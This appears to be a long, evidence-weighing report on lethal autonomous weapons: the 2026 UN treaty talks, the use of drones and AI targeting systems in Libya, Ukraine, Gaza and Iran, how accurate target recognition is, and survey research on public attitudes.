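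In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch judged that the report did not reflect all the progress of the talks but was enough to start negotiating a treaty. The CCW's Seventh Review Conference was to decide in November whether to start those negotiations.

### How many states wanted a treaty

In 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. Liu (2025) predicted in *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* that states would miss that deadline because they disagreed about the definition and how to ensure human control. By the autumn of 2026 states had a definition, and most wanted to go further.

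The size of that majority depends on the question asked. In *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), Automated Decision Research counted over 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text, up from 42 a year before. Of these, 66 were parties to the CCW, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026). *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* by Løvold (2026), whose newsletter favours a treaty, puts the number of countries supporting a new treaty at 130. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states during the November conference. Its *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* presents them all as supporters of such an instrument, while Jurist describes them as either supporting one or being open to negotiating one.

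The largest majorities came in the United Nations General Assembly. It passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023, by 152 votes to 4 with 11 abstentions. On 29 October 2026 its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, voted by 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, for a resolution urging the CCW to move to negotiations. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) lists the five opponents as the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea. The United States had voted for the 2023 resolution. The 2026 majority was large partly because the resolution asked for "an instrument" without specifying that it should be binding. Such resolutions can't compel the CCW to act.

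### The Review Conference of November 2026

Seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027, leading to a draft protocol the same year. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who chaired the relevant committee, proposed a slower schedule of 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028. Løvold reports that a clear majority at first backed a binding protocol by 2028.

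The conference opened on 16 November, and Russia objected to the agenda on the first day. According to *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026), Russia also kept out observers, including the European Union, so delegates carried on informally. Two EU diplomats told Politico that several American allies were also resisting binding rules.

| State or group | What it wanted |
|---|---|
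| The seven sponsors | A protocol negotiated in 2027 |
| France | A "hybrid document", partly binding |
| Germany | An "international instrument", not necessarily a binding protocol |
| China | A mandate acceptable to all, reached by consensus |
| India | More time for discussion, and no stigma on the technology |
| United Kingdom, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Turkey | No binding rules, according to the two EU diplomats |
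| United States | Five more years of talks, on voluntary guidelines |
| Russia | More discussion, but no negotiations |

The entries for China and India come from their statements in September, and they may have shifted by November.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording changed during the last night. The majority first gave up the word "protocol" and accepted an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning, the text on the screen contained a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected to both phrases. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions was gone. Negotiators announced the deal an hour later, on Saturday 21 November.

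The expert group will therefore spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an instrument whose legal force is undecided. Accounts differ on whether the decision mentions a binding protocol as a possible result, but they agree that it doesn't require one. When the group finishes, the parties must again reach consensus on what to do with the text. They have missed the Secretary-General's target by at least two years and may never meet it.

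Jurist reports that the Swiss government, whose ambassador Julien Thöni presided, called the result a "significant step forward" and pointed out that the consensus rule had made an immediate treaty mandate impossible. The ICRC, which had asked for binding rules within a year, regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Stop Killer Robots criticised the mandate as diluted and said it would delay a ban on autonomous weapons aimed at people. The Swiss assessment is fair if the result is compared with the earlier mandate, which asked only for "elements", but the conference settled none of the disputes about what the instrument should forbid.

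### With the main military powers or without them

Those who want to stay in the CCW argue that rules achieve little unless they cover the states that build and use the weapons. South Korea made this point in September, when it called for all major states to take part so that the work would remain "practical, effective, and unified". Some supporters of a treaty agree, including South Africa, which wanted a clear mandate to negotiate but warned that moving to another forum would deepen divisions. The September report supports this view, because Russia, China and the United States all accepted its description of an autonomous weapon. If one of them later denies that a drone fits the description, other governments can hold it to the text it accepted.

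Because the CCW works by consensus, the most reluctant state determines how strict the text can be. The CCW parties adopted their last protocol, on unexploded munitions, in 2003. In September, Panama doubted that the expert group would be worth keeping without a mandate to negotiate, and suggested cutting its meetings to five days a year.

States that want a treaty could negotiate one outside the CCW. Governments did this for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and for cluster munitions in 2008, after the CCW had failed to ban either. The General Assembly can also adopt a treaty by majority vote, as it did with the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013 after three states had blocked consensus. A disarmament adviser at the ICRC argued that the mine and cluster-munition treaties made even states that had not joined them reluctant to violate their prohibitions, according to the Chinese news site Huxiu's *致命自主武器管控谈判破裂，美俄联手删除人类审查条款*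 (2026).

More recent events weaken that argument. The United States, which joined neither treaty, sent cluster munitions to Ukraine in 2023 and anti-personnel mines in 2024. Lithuania left the cluster-munitions treaty in 2025 and, along with four other countries close to Russia, decided to leave the mine treaty. The taboo influenced states less once they feared an invasion.

Autonomy would also be harder to stigmatise than mines, because a mine is easy to recognise, while a drone's wreckage may not show whether a person or software picked the target. The definition agreed in September would help a little, since inspectors could examine what a drone was able to do rather than how its crew had used it.

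A treaty without the main military powers could still affect them indirectly. If it banned making and transferring certain weapons, as the deleted paragraph would have done, companies in the member states could no longer supply those weapons to the main powers. The size of the effect would depend on whether the member states made parts that those powers could not easily get elsewhere.

The prospect of such a treaty could also strengthen its supporters inside the CCW. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that Brazil, Ireland, Belgium and Austria had softened their demands in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing. Russia and the United States had less to fear, since a failed conference would have left them as free as before. But if the other states had a second negotiation ready, the powers that blocked the first would risk having no say in the rules.

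## How have the criteria been applied in recent wars?

Armed forces were using the technology in Libya, Ukraine, Gaza and Iran while diplomats in Geneva argued over definitions. In Libya and Ukraine, the disputed machines are drones that can finish an attack, and perhaps begin one, without an operator. In Gaza and Iran, they are decision-support systems, which propose targets that people then attack with ordinary bombs and missiles. Armed forces rarely publish their software settings, so most accounts rely on anonymous officials, manufacturers or the enemy.

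### Libya: a paragraph in a UN report

In March 2020 Libya's UN-backed government began an offensive against the forces of Khalifa Haftar, who had been trying to take Tripoli. Turkey supported the government with military equipment, including the Kargu-2, a small attack drone made by the Turkish company STM. A United Nations panel of experts (2021) wrote that large armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had "hunted down and remotely engaged" supply convoys and retreating troops. The panel added that operators had programmed the autonomous weapons to attack without a data connection, which it called "a true 'fire, forget and find' capability".

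The paragraph doesn't show that a machine hunted and killed people by itself, although many news outlets took it to mean that one had done so for the first time. The word "or" leaves open whether a Kargu-2 or a remotely piloted aircraft made any particular attack. The panel described what the weapons could do without a connection, but did not identify a strike in which one attacked without a connection. As KPBS (2021) noted, an operator can also fly the Kargu-2 manually. A drone that keeps going without a connection may only be pursuing a target that a person has already marked.

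The panel did not name anyone killed by a Kargu-2. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) notes that the panel did not say for certain that such systems killed anyone. The experts were investigating breaches of an arms embargo, so they needed to show that Turkey had delivered the weapon, not which mode its crew had used. They drew on confidential military sources, UN reporting, published analyses and social media commentary for their account of the fighting.

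STM denied that the drone could strike autonomously, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*. The denial is also weak evidence, because the company had an obvious interest in making it after the report came out. Nobody has published the target profile or the confidence threshold that the crews used, if they used either. An autonomous attack may have happened in Libya, but the public evidence doesn't establish that it did.

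### Ukraine and Russia: steering the last stretch

Most attack drones in Ukraine need a constant link to an operator. CSIS reports that a strike by a single small drone typically takes three to six people, including a pilot, an engineer who prepares the explosive and a commander who decides whether to attack. Drones carry out roughly 80% of strike missions on both sides, so each army works hard to jam the other's signals. Hills and buildings also block the signals, often when the drone drops low to attack.

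Terminal guidance is software that takes over for this last stretch. In a typical system it works as follows:

1. The operator flies the drone by video, finds a vehicle and marks it on the screen.
2. The software stores what the marked part of the image looks like.
3. In each new video frame, the software searches near the vehicle's last position for the closest match and steers towards it.
4. If the link fails, the software continues to steer until the drone hits.

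A drone with this software is a semi-autonomous weapon, because a person has chosen the particular vehicle. Nobody has to set a confidence threshold for deciding whether the vehicle is a tank. Any match score the software may calculate measures whether the object is still the one the operator marked. If the operator has mistaken a farmer's lorry for a military one, the software will still follow it.

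The software can also make mistakes. If smoke or trees hide the vehicle, the software may lock on to another one nearby, and the operator can't correct the error once the link has failed. But there is little time for such errors. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers the last 500 metres in 18 seconds, whereas a Harpy can search for hours.

The most widely quoted hit rates come from a March 2025 CSIS study by Kateryna Bondar, who later co-wrote the centre's paper on defining autonomy. She reported that about 10 to 20% of manually controlled drones hit their targets, compared with 70 to 80% of those with autonomous guidance. At the midpoints of these ranges, an army needs an average of almost seven drones per hit under manual control and about 1.3 with autonomous guidance.

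These are wartime estimates rather than results from a controlled trial, and success must vary with the jamming, the weather and the pilot's skill. They also measure only whether the drone reached its intended target, not whether that target was lawful. If operators chose wrong targets as often as before, the better guidance behind the rise from 15% to 75% would also make more of the mistaken attacks succeed.

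Operation Spiderweb in June 2025 was a well-known use of partial autonomy. Ukraine's security service smuggled drones into Russia in lorries and attacked bombers at several airbases. It said operators controlled the drones, but that AI helped some that lost their signal continue along planned routes. People had chosen the aircraft as targets long before the launch.

### Drones that search for targets themselves

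Terminal guidance is useless if the link fails before the operator has marked a target. To attack anyway, the drone needs software that can recognise a target unaided, which makes it an autonomous weapon. Both kinds of drone can use the same camera and much of the same computing hardware, so an army can move from one to the other largely by changing the software.

Russia's V2U appears to be such a drone. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence service published an analysis of its components, which included a commercial Nvidia processor. The service concluded that the V2U could search for and select targets by itself and navigate by comparing the ground below with stored images. Ukraine has an interest in portraying Russian weapons as reckless, but an inspection of hardware is better evidence than the paragraph about Libya. Still, the inspection shows only what the drone can do. No public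 record gives the V2U's confidence threshold or shows how many of the objects it attacked were military.

The CSIS paper describes the V2U as fully autonomous, yet it also states that "no one has fielded true end-to-end edge autonomy" and that Russia has come closest. Both statements could be true, because the paper sets a high standard for end-to-end autonomy. The drone must receive a goal, plan its own route, find a target and choose how to strike it. A V2U that people send to a particular area could fall short of that standard and still be an autonomous weapon under the American directive.

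In Ukraine, according to CSIS, automatic target recognition and help with navigation are already routine. When recognition software draws a box around a possible tank, the pilot still decides whether to attack it. The available sources support only the conclusion that both sides widely use software that assists a human decision, and that Russia has probably fielded some drones that can make that decision without a human.

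### Gaza: Gospel and Lavender

The Israeli military's Gospel system proposes buildings and other structures as targets. The military has acknowledged using it, and said in 2023 that it was meant to produce recommendations that a human analyst would compare with their own findings. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said the same year that analysts had once produced about 50 targets a year in Gaza. He said the military's target-finding system produced 100 a day in the 2021 war, and that Israel attacked about half of them.

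Lavender rates people, and its use is much more disputed. In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation in *+972 Magazine*, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war. They said Lavender compared people's data with that of known militants and gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. At its peak it had marked about 37,000 people.

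According to these officers, analysts checked a random sample of several hundred names early in the war and found that about 90% had links to Hamas. The army then let officers treat the list much like an order. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, mostly to make sure the target was a man. Other software alerted the army when a marked person entered his family home, and the army often attacked him there.

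The officers also said that, in the first weeks of the war, the army accepted the deaths of up to 15 or 20 civilians in an attack on one junior militant, and sometimes more than 100 in an attack on a senior commander. *The New York Times* supported part of this account in December 2024, when it reported an order from 7 October 2023 that let mid-ranking officers approve strikes endangering up to 20 civilians. The military acknowledged that it had changed its rules after the Hamas attack that day, but said it had acted lawfully.

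The military rejected the main claims about Lavender. It said it did not use AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone was one, and that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack. It also said analysts had to examine each target independently and officers assessed the proportionality of each strike. To counter this, Abraham cited a 2023 lecture in which the head of an Israeli intelligence unit's AI centre described a tool that found militants by their similarity to known ones. But the lecturer also stressed that people made the final decisions.

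No outside investigator has had access to the software, its records or the sample. The six accounts agree on important points, and the officers described their own conduct, which makes pure invention unlikely. But the accounts can't show that every unit worked this way or that the army did so throughout the war. The evidence is strong that Israel used software to produce targets at great speed, fairly strong that it accepted high civilian losses, and weaker on how much checking a typical name received.

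### How a list can set the threshold

Lavender does not fire weapons, and by every account a person ordered each strike. But the software could still have determined how certain an identification had to be. Suppose a list has 1,000 names, of which 900 are militants and 100 are not, and an officer checks only whether each person is a man. If all the militants are men and 10 of the others are women, the officer removes those 10 names and approves the remaining 990. The share of correct names rises only from 90% to about 91%, so almost all of the certainty comes from the software, even though the officer made a decision on each of the 1,000 names.

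A useful check takes time because the officer has to consider information that the software did not use or used badly. At 20 seconds a name, one officer can get through a list of 1,000 names in under six hours. At two hours a name, the same list would take 2,000 hours. If an army wants the whole list by the next day, that deadline limits how carefully its officers can check each name.

Someone must also decide how high a score puts a person on the list. One of Abraham's sources said that the number of marked people kept changing because it depended on where the army set the bar for what counted as a Hamas operative. Lowering the bar adds people whom the software rates as less likely to be operatives, so a figure of 90% from a sample at one setting may not hold at a lower one. Another officer recalled adding about 1,200 people to a tracking system on his own initiative because the number of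 attacks had fallen. By his account, a junior officer had in effect lowered the threshold for attacking people, though nobody described it that way.

Even if the 90% figure is correct, it leaves out most of the danger to civilians. It concerns a person's links to Hamas, which are not enough to make someone a lawful target, and it doesn't count the family in the house. If an army attacked 100 listed men and accepted up to 15 civilian deaths each time, about 10 of the men would be misidentified, but the army would have accepted up to 1,500 other deaths. Actual deaths could be far lower, since 15 was reportedly a limit and not an average. Better software could reduce the number of misidentified men, but it would not change how many other deaths the army accepts.

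### The United States in Venezuela and Iran

NOTUS lists Venezuela and Iran among the large operations in which the Pentagon has pushed to use AI. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in February 2026 that American forces had used Anthropic's model Claude in the January raid that captured President Nicolás Maduro. The public evidence doesn't show what Claude did in the raid or whether it chose a target.

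Much more is known about Iran, where the American air campaign began on 28 February 2026. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes the role of Palantir's Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven. The system combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other data into one picture. It can also suggest which unit should attack a target, with which weapon and from which direction. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March that commanders could go from identifying a target to acting on it within the system.

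Claude became part of Maven in late 2024. According to Klare, commanders could use the combined system to list targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by importance. After an attack, it could read the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign, confirmed in a briefing that his forces used AI tools to sift data, and said the tools helped leaders make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react".

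The White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days, or about one every four minutes. NOTUS reports that Claude helped to organise 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours, while The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes about 1,000 suggested targets on the first day. We can't work out from these figures how long people spent on each target, because many officers worked in parallel and analysts had prepared some of the targets years before. The Pentagon says that a person remained in the loop for critical decisions, but it has not published how much certainty it required or how much time its reviewers had.

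### The school at Minab

On the first morning of the war, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that documents civilian casualties, has named at least 157 of the dead, including 123 children aged 13 or under. Members of the U.S. Senate (2026) cited reports of at least 175 deaths and wrote that the strike would be the American military's largest civilian casualty incident since 1991.

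The United States has not published its inquiry's findings. According to Airwars, as of June the country had said only that the explosion "correlated" with American strikes on a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Cooper said the investigation was complex because the school was on an active cruise missile site, according to Iran International's *CENTCOM chief says Iran school was on active missile site* (2026). On 20 October Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the inquiry was continuing and the results would be released when the time came, according to the Russian state agency RIA Novosti (2026).

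In March, officials privately told The New York Times (2026) that the military had preliminarily found the United States responsible for a Tomahawk missile strike on the school, and that outdated targeting data might have caused it. Two officials gave The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) the same account of American responsibility. The school had once been part of the neighbouring base, and the military's records apparently still listed it as such.

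In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Tim Kaine (Kaine, 2026) cited public reporting that an analyst had questioned the record as early as 2019, but that the military had kept revalidating the school as a target. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* adds that satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance. A reviewer who looked only at the old information would have had little reason to doubt it.

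A more serious allegation is that senior officers bypassed database warnings that some of the intelligence was badly out of date. Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence* cites sources who said the officers did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) repeats the allegation but relies on the same CNN sources, so it doesn't confirm it.

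Cohen also reported that an independent officer had submitted findings to Central Command in April, and that by early July the military had not begun the full intelligence review that normally follows a notable strike. His sources saw this as an attempt to limit the political damage. An American official replied that the inquiry replaced the usual review and needed more time because the failures went back years.

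The role of AI remains unclear. Klare writes that, according to a preliminary assessment, the school was added to an AI-generated list without adequate human supervision. But officials told *The New York Times* that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and Semafor's sources blamed people. These accounts may be compatible. The false record predates the link between Claude and Maven, so Claude didn't create it. But software that assembles lists from old records can quickly pass their errors on to a commander in a convincing form.

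A higher threshold for image recognition would probably not have saved the school, because the missiles seem to have hit the building that people had chosen. In terms of the duty to verify a target, the failure was in judging whether the information was reliable. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts hope more automation will help, for example by comparing military records with Google Maps and flagging conflicts for a person to examine. Such a check might well have found the school. But if commanders did bypass the existing warnings, another would help only if the rules blocked the strike until someone had resolved it.

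### Which of the older limits still hold

The table compares these wars with the limits that armed forces mostly kept to before 2012. It includes decision-support systems, which don't fire, because they show what armed forces now allow software to influence. Libya is missing because nobody has established what the Kargu-2 did there.

| Older limit | Ukraine and Russia | Gaza | Iran |
|---|---|---|---|
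| Objects, not people | Operators mark soldiers as well as vehicles | Lavender reportedly listed individual people | Lists consisted largely of military and industrial sites |
| Few civilians nearby | Often true at the front, but not in towns | Not observed | Not observed at Minab |
| Too little time for a person to decide | Jamming, not speed, is the main reason for autonomy | Software served to produce more targets | Software served to attack faster than Iran could recover |
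| A person supervises | Until the link fails | A person approved each strike, reportedly after seconds in some cases | The Pentagon says a person stayed in the loop |

The limit on place has loosened most. An empty sea could make up for Phalanx's crude target profile, but in Gaza and Minab, protecting civilians depended on the quality of a record and on the people who checked it. The limit on time has also changed its meaning. A ship's crew has only seconds to respond to an approaching missile, while an army working through a list of buildings or sleeping men usually sets its own pace, though it may have military reasons to hurry.

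The rule that a person chooses or approves each target has held in the best-documented cases, though the V2U may already be an exception. No public evidence conclusively shows that a weapon in any of these wars found and killed a person whom nobody had selected. The way people approve targets has changed much more. A Ukrainian pilot who marks a vehicle has at least seen it on video, while an officer who approves a name or a building from a list may have seen only what the software and database supplied.

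## How well do machines identify targets, and how well do people think they do?

An officer who approves a target from a list depends on the software that produced it, often without knowing how accurate that software is. Few measurements of its accuracy are public. The best-known figures come from the American military and show that recognition software performs far worse than people in some conditions. There is much more research on public opinion of autonomous weapons, and it offers little evidence that ordinary people overrate them.

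### Why a radar is easier to identify than a person

An air-defence radar has to transmit to find aircraft, and each type sends out pulses with a characteristic frequency, length and rhythm, so the Harpy only has to compare those pulses with its library. Missiles are easy to recognise because very little else flies straight at a ship, just above the waves, at hundreds of metres a second. Ships are large metal objects on a fairly uniform background, so a radar or infrared camera can find them from far away, though telling a warship from a merchant ship of the same size is harder.

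Even a perfect match identifies only the type of equipment, not its owner. Russia and Ukraine both use Soviet-designed S-300 air-defence systems, so a weapon that searched for the S-300's radar signal could not distinguish one army's systems from the other's by that signal alone.

Vehicles on land are harder to identify. Drivers park them under trees and against walls, and mud or a tarpaulin changes their outline. An army may also drive the same model of pickup truck as local farmers.

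People are the hardest targets to identify, because their legal status depends on what they are doing and why. A man holding a rifle on camera could be an enemy soldier, a police officer, a shepherd guarding his flock or a fighter about to surrender. Software that detected rifles perfectly still could not determine which of these people it may attack. Better cameras and more training would help only a little, since much of the missing information is not in the image.

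Buildings can pose the same problem. The American military apparently relied on an outdated database entry for the school at Minab. The Decoder reports that an automated system called MARS was due to replace the database but is years behind schedule, and that government auditors had pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. Image recognition could have helped only if someone had set it to look for signs of a school.

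### When conditions change

Developers train recognition software on large numbers of images that people have labelled. The software adjusts its internal settings until its answers match the labels, and it may use any feature that separates the categories in those images. If most of the tanks in the training images stand on bare earth, the software can become more likely to identify an object on bare earth as a tank. This does no harm while new images resemble the training images, but accuracy can fall steeply when they don't.

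In 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson described a US Air Force test of an experimental targeting program. According to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, an article on the news site Defense One, the program performed well on data from a sensor that looked for a single surface-to-surface missile at a slanting angle. Testers then gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. The program was right only about 25% of the time, although its confidence scores implied 90%. Simpson blamed the training data.

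The threshold formula gives a rough estimate of the harm such an error would do. If hitting a wrong object is 9 times as bad as hitting a real target is good, firing does more good than harm on average only when accuracy is above 90%. At 25% accuracy, each shot would on average do net harm equal to 6.5 times the benefit of a hit. A commander who relied on the scores would have had no warning, because they stayed high while accuracy fell sharply.

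Simpson gave round numbers in public remarks about one experimental program, so they are not a reliable guide to how far other software would miss. But the cause, a change in viewing angle, is ordinary, since a drone that circles a target sees it from many angles within a minute.

In 2024, Bloomberg published a comparison of Project Maven's image recognition with human analysts. Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, while analysts working with the army's 18th Airborne Corps were correct 84% of the time, according to *Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets*. In snow or other bad weather, or when visibility was poor, Maven's rate fell below 30%, according to Air Force Times. Snow also hides tanks from people, so the fairest comparison would test analysts on the same snowy images.

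The 60% figure leaves out false positives and the base rate. In the earlier example of an area with 20 military vehicles among 1,000, software that detected 60% of the military ones would find 12. If it also misread 1% of the civilian vehicles as military, about 55% of the vehicles it identified as military would be military. If it misread 10%, only about 11% would be.

The army also has analysts look at what Maven marks. Together they can do better than either alone if they make different mistakes. If Maven missed 40% of tanks, analysts missed 16%, and the two sets of misses were unrelated, only about 6% of the tanks would escape both. In practice the misses are probably related, since a tank under snow or netting is hard for both to spot. And if the army counts everything marked by either one as a target, it gets the false positives of both.

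### Decoys and disguises

An enemy can change the conditions on purpose. Paul Scharre, who co-wrote the 2015 survey of autonomous weapons, gives an example in his 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*. Engineers working with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, spent six days training a detection system on marines walking around in front of it. They then challenged eight marines to reach the system without being detected. Two somersaulted across the open ground, two shuffled up under a cardboard box, and one disguised himself as a fir tree. All eight succeeded, although any human sentry would have noticed the box.

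Armies at war use similar tricks. Russia has laid car tyres on the wings of parked bombers. In 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that tyres on the wings made it hard for many computer vision models to recognise a plane.

Decoys and disguises cause opposite mistakes in the software. A wooden rocket launcher causes a false positive, which normally wastes a munition and harms nobody unless people are standing nearby. A real launcher hidden under a lorry's canvas cover causes a false negative. The attacker may respond by retraining the software to treat canvas-covered lorries as possible launchers, and every civilian lorry with a canvas cover will then get a higher score. So a disguise that at first prevents an attack can later endanger civilians who had nothing to do with it.

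Combining sensors makes convincing decoys more expensive to build. A wooden launcher looks right to a camera but gives off no engine heat and reflects radar poorly. Decoy makers can add a heater and some metal, so the attacker then has to look for another difference. Retraining works well against tricks the developers have already seen, but the training data can't include tricks the enemy hasn't invented yet. This makes accuracy in war harder to predict than accuracy in snow.

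### What has improved since

Recognition software has very probably improved since Bloomberg published its figures, but outsiders cannot easily tell by how much. In 2026, after the strike on Minab, Air Force Times still relied on the Maven comparison and the 2021 test to describe the technology's limits.

Some of the newer evidence concerns speed. CSET's *Beyond Targeting*, a 2026 report from a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the 18th Airborne Corps used the Maven Smart System to do with 20 people what had taken 2,000 in 2003. This comparison does not measure how many targets were correct, and 20 people have fewer chances than 2,000 to notice a mistake.

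In a 2025 Air Force experiment, AI produced more plans of attack than people did, and faster, but some of its plans would not have worked. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the errors were subtle, like choosing the wrong sensor for the weather. Such errors take more expertise to find than absurd ones. The general who described the results expected later versions to make fewer errors, but wanted people to keep checking the plans for the foreseeable future. The experiment tested planning rather than target recognition, but a plan with the wrong sensor could easily lead to a wrong identification.

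General AI models have improved greatly over the same period. The best ones now solve research problems in mathematics and science, carry out long software projects and interpret images together with text. These abilities matter for identifying targets, especially at headquarters, where a model could check proposed targets against public maps. A check of this kind might have found the school at Minab.

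The same progress is much weaker evidence of how well a small drone can find a launcher in fog. The drone's computer is tiny compared with a data centre, and its camera may never capture the detail needed to identify the target. Developers may have only a handful of images of the enemy's newest equipment. Mathematicians can also check a model's proofs, and developers can use those checks to improve the next model, but after a strike it may take months to find out what the weapon hit, if anyone ever does. An army that wants to know how well a new system identifies targets still has to test it with the sensor it will use and against people trying to fool it.

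### What the public thinks of autonomous weapons

When pollsters describe autonomous weapons in general terms, most people oppose them. Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* reports a late 2018 survey of 18,795 adults, in which 61% opposed using them in war and 22% supported it. Americans opposed it by 52% to 24%. Israelis were evenly split, with 41% on each side, and Indians supported it by 50% to 37%.

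People can oppose a weapon without thinking it inaccurate. *Algorithmic Aversion?*, by Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka, cites a later Ipsos survey in which 66% of opponents felt that letting machines decide to kill would cross a moral line, and 42% worried about technical failures.

Poll answers also depend on how the questions are worded. *How to Engage the Public* (2015), a paper on polling about these weapons, warns that emotional language, human-like descriptions of robots and questions about one particular use can bias the results. Ipsos told respondents that autonomous weapons "would be capable" of selecting targets, unlike current drones, whose targets people select. Respondents who had never heard of the Harpy could have concluded that no such weapon existed yet.

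A more recent survey found milder attitudes. For *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States, how appropriate they found six military uses of AI. The survey took place in January 2026, and the uses ranged from analysing satellite images to a defence system that "automatically detects and destroys enemy units" without human intervention. That system received the lowest rating in every country, but only its British average, 3.89, was below the midpoint of the 1-to-7 scale.

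The question probably explains part of the difference from the Ipsos results. It described a defensive machine and called what the machine destroyed "enemy units", which assumes that the machine had identified them correctly. Someone could accept a machine that destroys only enemy units but reject one that sometimes destroys buses.

In 2016, Michael Horowitz, who later worked on the Pentagon's directive, reported two survey experiments that varied the circumstances in which Americans were asked to consider autonomous weapons. Participants were more willing to support developing the weapons if other countries or armed groups were doing so, and more willing to support using them if they would protect American troops. In *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (Duck of Minerva, 2016), a reply to critics, he stressed that opposition is "contextual" and depends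 on how necessary the weapons seem.

In a 2018 survey experiment, Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter found that Americans who had watched more science fiction films about frightening armed machines were more likely to oppose autonomous weapons. This is a correlation, and people who dislike such machines may remember the films better. It also doesn't show that the viewers doubted the technology's abilities. The robots in these films tend to be very good at finding people, so a viewer could overrate the real machines and oppose them for that reason.

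### How stated accuracy changes opinion

Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka tested the effect of accuracy directly in June 2022 by asking 999 Americans to imagine a United Nations force fighting Boko Haram insurgents in Nigeria. The commander wants to attack a suspected training camp in a village and can send either a drone whose pilot chooses the target or one whose computer does. The researchers varied what they told each group about how often each drone had mistaken civilians for insurgents in earlier operations.

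| What participants read about the risk of misidentifying civilians | Share who preferred the autonomous drone |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7% |
| Both drones carry the same risk | About 13% |
| The piloted drone carries a somewhat higher risk | About 60% |
| The piloted drone carries a much higher risk | About 65% |

The researchers report the 7% directly, and the other shares are approximations based on their odds ratios. In the group that read nothing, the odds of preferring the autonomous drone were about 7 to 93. Reading that the risks were equal doubled those odds, and reading that the piloted drone was somewhat riskier multiplied them by a further factor of ten. Describing the piloted drone as much riskier, rather than somewhat riskier, made no statistically significant difference.

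A modest advantage in accuracy was therefore enough to win over a majority. But about a third of participants still preferred the pilot even when the pilot was much more likely to hit civilians, so their objection can't have been only about mistakes. It doesn't seem to have been mainly about accountability either, since telling a fifth group that officers would be held responsible for unlawful deaths did not significantly raise support for the autonomous drone.

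Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, in *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, extended this work to Brazil, Germany and China as well as the United States. Information about risk had similar effects in all four countries, although Chinese respondents were more supportive of autonomous weapons overall. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference.

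These experiments show what people would choose if they knew the error rates. Outside an experiment, the figures usually come from an armed force or a manufacturer, which may have tested the weapon in easier conditions than those in which it will be used. If the public believed a figure like the 90% in the Air Force test, it might support a weapon that it would reject if it knew the accuracy was 25%. Nobody has shown that this has happened, but accuracy affected support enough in the experiments to give sellers a reason to advertise high accuracy.

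### Do people expect too much?

People can overestimate how accurate a machine is, how independently it acts, or how soon it will improve. A person can hold one of these beliefs without the others, and the evidence for each is different.

The American public expects slower progress in AI than people who work on it do. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared American adults with staff at Anthropic. It found that 39% of the adults and 91% of the staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Only 5% of American workers thought that AI would be able to do at least four-fifths of their current work by then, compared with more than half of the staff. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026 Chapter 9 Public Opinion* (2026) reports that experts also expect AI to spread through workplaces much faster than the public does.

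Adults in the survey and Anthropic employees largely agreed about what AI can already do. *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the survey, reports that 10,980 adults and 1,334 employees judged eight tasks, from writing everyday emails to making a Nobel-level discovery. Their agreement is evidence against the view that the public is far more credulous than insiders, but it is not conclusive, because both groups could be wrong in the same way and Anthropic's staff have reasons to think well of its products. The analysis also left out adults who answered "don't know", between 12% and 21% depending on the question. None of the eight tasks involved identifying military targets, so applying the result to weapons is conjecture.

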